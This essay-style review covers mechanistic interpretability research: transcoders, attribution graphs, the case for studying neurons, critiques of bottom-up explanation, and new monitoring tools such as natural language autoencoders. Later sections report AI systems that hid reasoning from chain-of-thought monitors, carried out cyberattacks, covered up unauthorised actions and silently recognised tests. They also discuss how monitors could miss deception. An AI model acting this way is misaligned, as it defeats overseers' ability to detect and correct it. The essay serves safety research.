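| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The outputs are identical on *p* itself. But lowering the first number should change only the first output, and the memorised feature changes all three. Anyone who inferred the mechanism from the transcoder would think that the three numbers depend on each other.

Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference in how the outputs of the transcoder and the original network respond to small changes in the input. The memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. He expects complications in real models. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty in ways that defeat its purpose, and if the original network uses superposition, its responses contain some interference that a good explanation should leave out. He asked readers to treat the note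 as preliminary.

Olah also pointed out that a transcoder can stray only so far from the model's own algorithm, because it has to reproduce the output of each layer in turn. Similarly, if two sorting programs agree on the contents of memory after every step, they are probably running the same algorithm. But Anthropic's attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers at once.

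*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from February 2026, argues that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for skipping steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand that takes four true-or-false inputs and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). The network's first layer works out whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table in the first layer and reproduced every output without activating any features in the second. An ordinary transcoder, trained layer by layer, found the second step.

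The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty, which increases more when another feature activates than when an already active feature writes to additional layers. A feature that writes with equal strength to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

A lookup table is unusually easy for a network with only 16 possible inputs, and may not be possible for larger problems. The researchers also compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B as it recited a software licence. The ordinary transcoders suggested that the model used general grammar with some memorised corrections, while the cross-layer one suggested almost pure memorisation. Nobody knows which account is right, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be the second.

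### How much an attribution graph explains

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

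"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reported that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and its published examples are mostly successes. The companion methods paper, "Circuit Tracing", tested how well a cross-layer transcoder could replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer model. With the best transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time.

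To make a graph add up on a particular prompt, the researchers add back the part of each activation that the features don't capture. In the notation of *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an activation is *a* = Σ *xᵢdᵢ* + ε, the sum of the active features plus an error, and ε appears in the graph as an "error node". An arrow from an error node means that something unexplained influenced the answer. The graphs also take as given which earlier words each attention head attends to, so they can't explain why it attends to those words.

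These corrections make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Experiments like the one with California are much better evidence because they change the original model and check whether the result matches the graph's prediction. They confirm that the features affect the answer in the expected way, but a graph could pass such a test and still omit intermediate steps.

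### Cammarata's case for studying neurons

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that neurons are already the units researchers should study. If he is right, researchers may be able to avoid most of the problems above, because they don't need to train a second network.

He and his colleagues re-examined both famous examples, according to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay. The neuron that fired at cat faces and the fronts of cars detected V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes and the spray from fireboats. Round shapes suppressed it. The "dog" neurons that seemed to hide a car feature detected symmetrical things facing the camera, which can be either cars or dogs. The team attributes the earlier mistake partly to feature visualization,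 which drifted towards dogs because the training photographs contained so many of them.

Leiphone reports that Cammarata also tested the effect of a neuron shortage by reducing one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. All ten neurons were interpretable and covered broader categories, such as curves at many angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, unrelated features should have shared neurons.

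Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neurons in modern models can take negative values, so he counts the positive and negative sides separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes many of the remaining oddities to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

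The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as he acknowledges. "V shapes" is a single job that covers both cats and cars, and a broad enough description could cover almost anything. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also used SAEs to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family Olah's team had described, and to split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. This is some evidence in favour of SAEs, though perhaps not decisive, because a mixture of two neighbouring curve detectors would respond to the angles between them whether or not the network ever uses that mixture.

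A companion study in November tested the claims about language models more strictly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given this description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

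Random text is an easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. But a successful simulation is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the description captures something the rest of the model uses.

Within weeks, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on which texts the team used, and asked for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and other unusual inputs. Safety researchers care most about such cases, and the BERT experiment had already shown how much an interpretation can change with the choice of text.

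inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% loss, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure also looked less impressive after a change in the counting. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active for every token, out of the test. With its neurons included, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons.

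In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet described an average token at one layer with fewer than 300 features, although it lost much more of the information. So clean neurons wouldn't by themselves make an explanation short. But a single behaviour may involve far fewer neurons. In 2025, researchers found that about a hundred were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects.

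Olah does not appear to have answered Cammarata publicly. Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program, have published results that mostly support the return to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

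Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between Olah's and Cammarata's. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. Linsefors expects something like superposition there because the stream has to carry information for many layers at once. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, where the interference would create too much noise, and she doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice. On her account, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if features overlap in the residual stream, which is where Anthropic trained its SAEs on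 Claude 3 Sonnet.

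## Whether full understanding is possible and can come in time

If Cammarata is right about neurons, the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than he once feared. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott think neither neurons nor SAE features are the right place to start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers article, they argued that people will probably never fully explain a large model by working up from its parts. Other researchers worry more that a full explanation, even if possible, may come after the systems it was supposed to make safe.

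### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott's case rests on four premises:

1. Neural networks are complex systems. Huge numbers of components interact weakly and nonlinearly, and the whole has properties that the components lack. Scientists usually study such systems from above. Meteorologists, for example, don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere.
2. Nobody has shown that models reason in steps a person could follow. People can't explain many of their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.
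3. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller model that did the same.
4. Any shorter account loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the cases where the danger lies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add a list of disappointments, including the BERT neurons, DeepMind's tests of SAEs, and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers in that study wanted to know how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. After months of work, they had found a small group of components that seemed to do this. But when they changed the format slightly, their account of those components worked less well, so it was at best a partial explanation.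 Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could understand a whole model at that pace. Still, techniques from work on much smaller models did locate the components, though it was harder to work out what the components were doing.

The comparison with drivers is weak because a driver can rely only on introspection. Researchers can record every number a network computes, rerun the same input, and change one number at a time.

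The argument depends mostly on its premise about compression. Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte shrinks the model a billion times, and nobody should expect an accurate summary at that ratio. But Olah wants something like source code, which can be very long and still useful. He never proposed to sum up a model in a paragraph. An engineer who wants to know whether a program of ten million lines can send email doesn't need to understand most of it. She can search for every command that opens a network connection and read the code around it, and the answer is a single word. Olah's question about whether deception features take part in certain circuits has the same form.

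A model that people can explain need not be wastefully large. Many of the weights presumably store knowledge, such as the street plan of San Francisco. A researcher could explain how the model looks up a street without listing the streets.

However, the engineer can trust her search only because she has all the code. If a tenth of it were missing, finding nothing would only tell her about the part she had. This makes the worry about edge cases much harder to answer. As long as SAEs miss the features that Olah called dark matter, no search of their dictionaries can show that a model will never deliberately do X, though a tool that only has to catch some cases of deception can still be useful with many features missing.

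Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers choose a concept such as honesty, compare the model's activations on examples with and without it, and look for a pattern across many neurons that distinguishes the two. They can then monitor, strengthen or suppress that pattern. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used the approach to make models more honest and more robust to attacks, and to make them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. He and Hiscott also argue for studying models as a whole on the grounds that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

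AxBench gives this approach some support. A simple version of it, the difference between average activations, beat SAE features there. But as with a linear probe, someone has to choose the concept first.

### Olah's five hurdles

Olah didn't think that sparse autoencoders had finished the job. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, in a note called "The Next Five Hurdles", he wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important problem. There had been so much progress on it that he now asked what else stood in the way of a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. His answer was:

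- Missing features. Researchers have extracted only a small fraction of what a large model represents.
- Cross-layer superposition. A model may spread one feature over neurons in several layers, so that a dictionary trained on a single layer finds only a piece of it.
- Attention superposition. Several attention heads may share one job while each also helps with others, so studying heads one at a time can mislead.
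- Interference weights. Even between correctly identified features, some connections are by-products of superposition and do nothing useful.
- Zooming out. Someone with a correct list of millions of features and connections would still have to turn it into an understanding of the whole model.

The triangle of features from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows where interference weights come from. Suppose an early layer writes feature *a* in the direction (1, 0), and a later layer reads feature *b* in the direction (−0.5, 0.87). Their dot product is −0.5, so *a* appears to strongly inhibit *b*. This connection exists only because three features share two dimensions. If *a* and *b* never occur together, the connection makes no difference to the model's behaviour, but a person reading the weights can't see that.

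Anthropic researchers have since worked on this problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that many of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. The team suspected that these were interference but had no further evidence. So Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model, broke its weights down into connections between interpretable parts, and scored each connection on how much it changed the output and whether it helped. If researchers could identify interference accurately, they could hope to delete it and read the circuits that remained. The paper appeared two years after Olah's list and studied a tiny model.

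Olah was optimistic because the five new problems, unlike superposition, did not block work on one another. Superposition had kept researchers from telling what neurons meant, which made it hard to study anything built from them. Different people could work on the new problems at the same time, and some easy gains seemed plausible because the problems were relatively unexplored. Researchers could also start studying what networks do straight away, and progress on any of the problems would make that easier.

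Researchers can save time by working on the problems in parallel, but a complete account still has to wait for the slowest one, which may well be dark matter. Solutions can also bring new problems. Anthropic built cross-layer transcoders partly to deal with cross-layer superposition, but their training turned out to favor skipping steps in the model's computation.

### Amodei's timetable

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a future "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

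He worried that this might be too late. AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. Anthropic therefore aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is less demanding than the full scan, but it is still ambitious because its deadline is three years before the earliest date in his bet.

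The essay's figures also show how much the team had left to find. Amodei wrote that it had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The features found would be about 3% of a billion, or closer to 1% without those that never fired in Anthropic's own sample. He acknowledged that researchers had traced, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected.

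To gain time, he wanted more scientists to join the field and other AI companies to invest more in it. He also supported laws that would make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argued that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that the country could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready.

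Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that his analogy suits their approach better. A medical MRI can show which brain areas are involved in a task, but it can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. They have a point, since a scan that finds most problems doesn't require a complete list of features.

As of December 2026, the deadline for the goal is at most about a year away, and Anthropic researchers' published audits don't show that they are close to meeting the goal. The 2025 auditing game and *AuditBench* both used problems that researchers had planted in the models.

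### DeepMind changes course

In July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He said models had proved messy, and he saw no realistic way for researchers to understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. But he thought that partial understanding had already been useful for safety and could become more so. The episode's introduction suggests a target of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety techniques filling the gaps.

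The value of a target like that depends on whether the misses are random. Suppose a monitor has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of catching each instance of deception. If the chances are independent, it will miss three instances in a row less than 1% of the time. But if it misses the same tenth of the model's concepts every time, as it would with dark matter, it will never catch deception that depends on one of them.

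In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained their team's new strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and choose those where their skills give them an advantage. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, linear probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something more complex only when those fail. Earlier that year, the team had found that a linear probe outperformed SAEs. They still see room for research driven by curiosity, but because it can drift into unproductive side questions, they recommend a time limit and a proxy task to validate the result.

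In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critic who writes as yogesh objects that the new approach will crowd out understanding. Interpretability has high overheads, yogesh argues, and must now compete with methods that don't, so the projects that survive will be those that beat a baseline, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been worse off considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

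I don't think the history settles much, because we rarely hear about the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Newton also had no deadline, but if Amodei's dates are even roughly right, a theory that matures in 2040 will be too late for the systems he worries about.

The worry that proxy tasks will crowd out exploration is harder to dismiss. Researchers have to state a problem before they can design a proxy task for it, which favours known problems over unknown ones. Nanda's team leaves some room for exploration but wants it to end in a test, and the BERT neurons show why. How much exploration survives will depend on how strictly researchers apply that test and how much time they allow before it.

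### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, where Olah's program is based, has moved in a similar direction. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey gave several reasons for favouring work that should matter within about 18 months.

Models are revealing less of their thinking in writing. Developers monitor them partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that developers urgently need better ways to monitor activations directly.

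Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its context led to the decision. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

These arguments rest on urgency. A developer whose model hides its reasoning needs a monitor now, even if a full account of the model will be possible in 2035. Part of the older agenda continues. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, though now at several levels of abstraction. Turner and colleagues began their August paper with the ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program.

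Lindsey is the update's only named author, so it is not evidence that Olah has given up his north star. But the new work resembles one of the fallbacks he described in 2021, understanding a model well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative right now.

### Translating activations into words

One of the team's newer methods is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It works like an SAE with a written description in place of the list of features:

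activation *h* → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → *ĥ*

The verbalizer is a language model that turns an activation, *h*, into a description. The reconstructor is another language model that produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*, from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. Reinforcement learning then trains them together to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Leaving important information out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it.

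Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. They then used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model might behave better when it thinks someone is checking. The researchers confirmed such findings by other means, such as varying the prompt.

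They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is stronger evidence for looking inside models than the 2025 auditing game, where the successful teams all had that data.

The main weakness is that training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. If the reconstructor learns to ignore a false detail, training does not penalize the verbalizer for including it. The two could also develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets a phrase differently from a human reader. yogesh objects that the verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it. With an SAE, researchers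 can at least see which features were active.

Investigators looking into a single incident can treat a description as a lead and check it with other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Such checks are much harder for a monitor that has to cover millions of conversations. If a description does not mention deception, the verbalizer may have left it out.

The team has also developed the Jacobian lens, which does not need a language model to write the explanation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many of these tables into one fixed linear map per layer, and uses it to read off the concepts an activation represents. Anthropic's October 2026 updates describe an improved version by Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which sorts activations into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings.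 It more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey still had to filter out spurious words.
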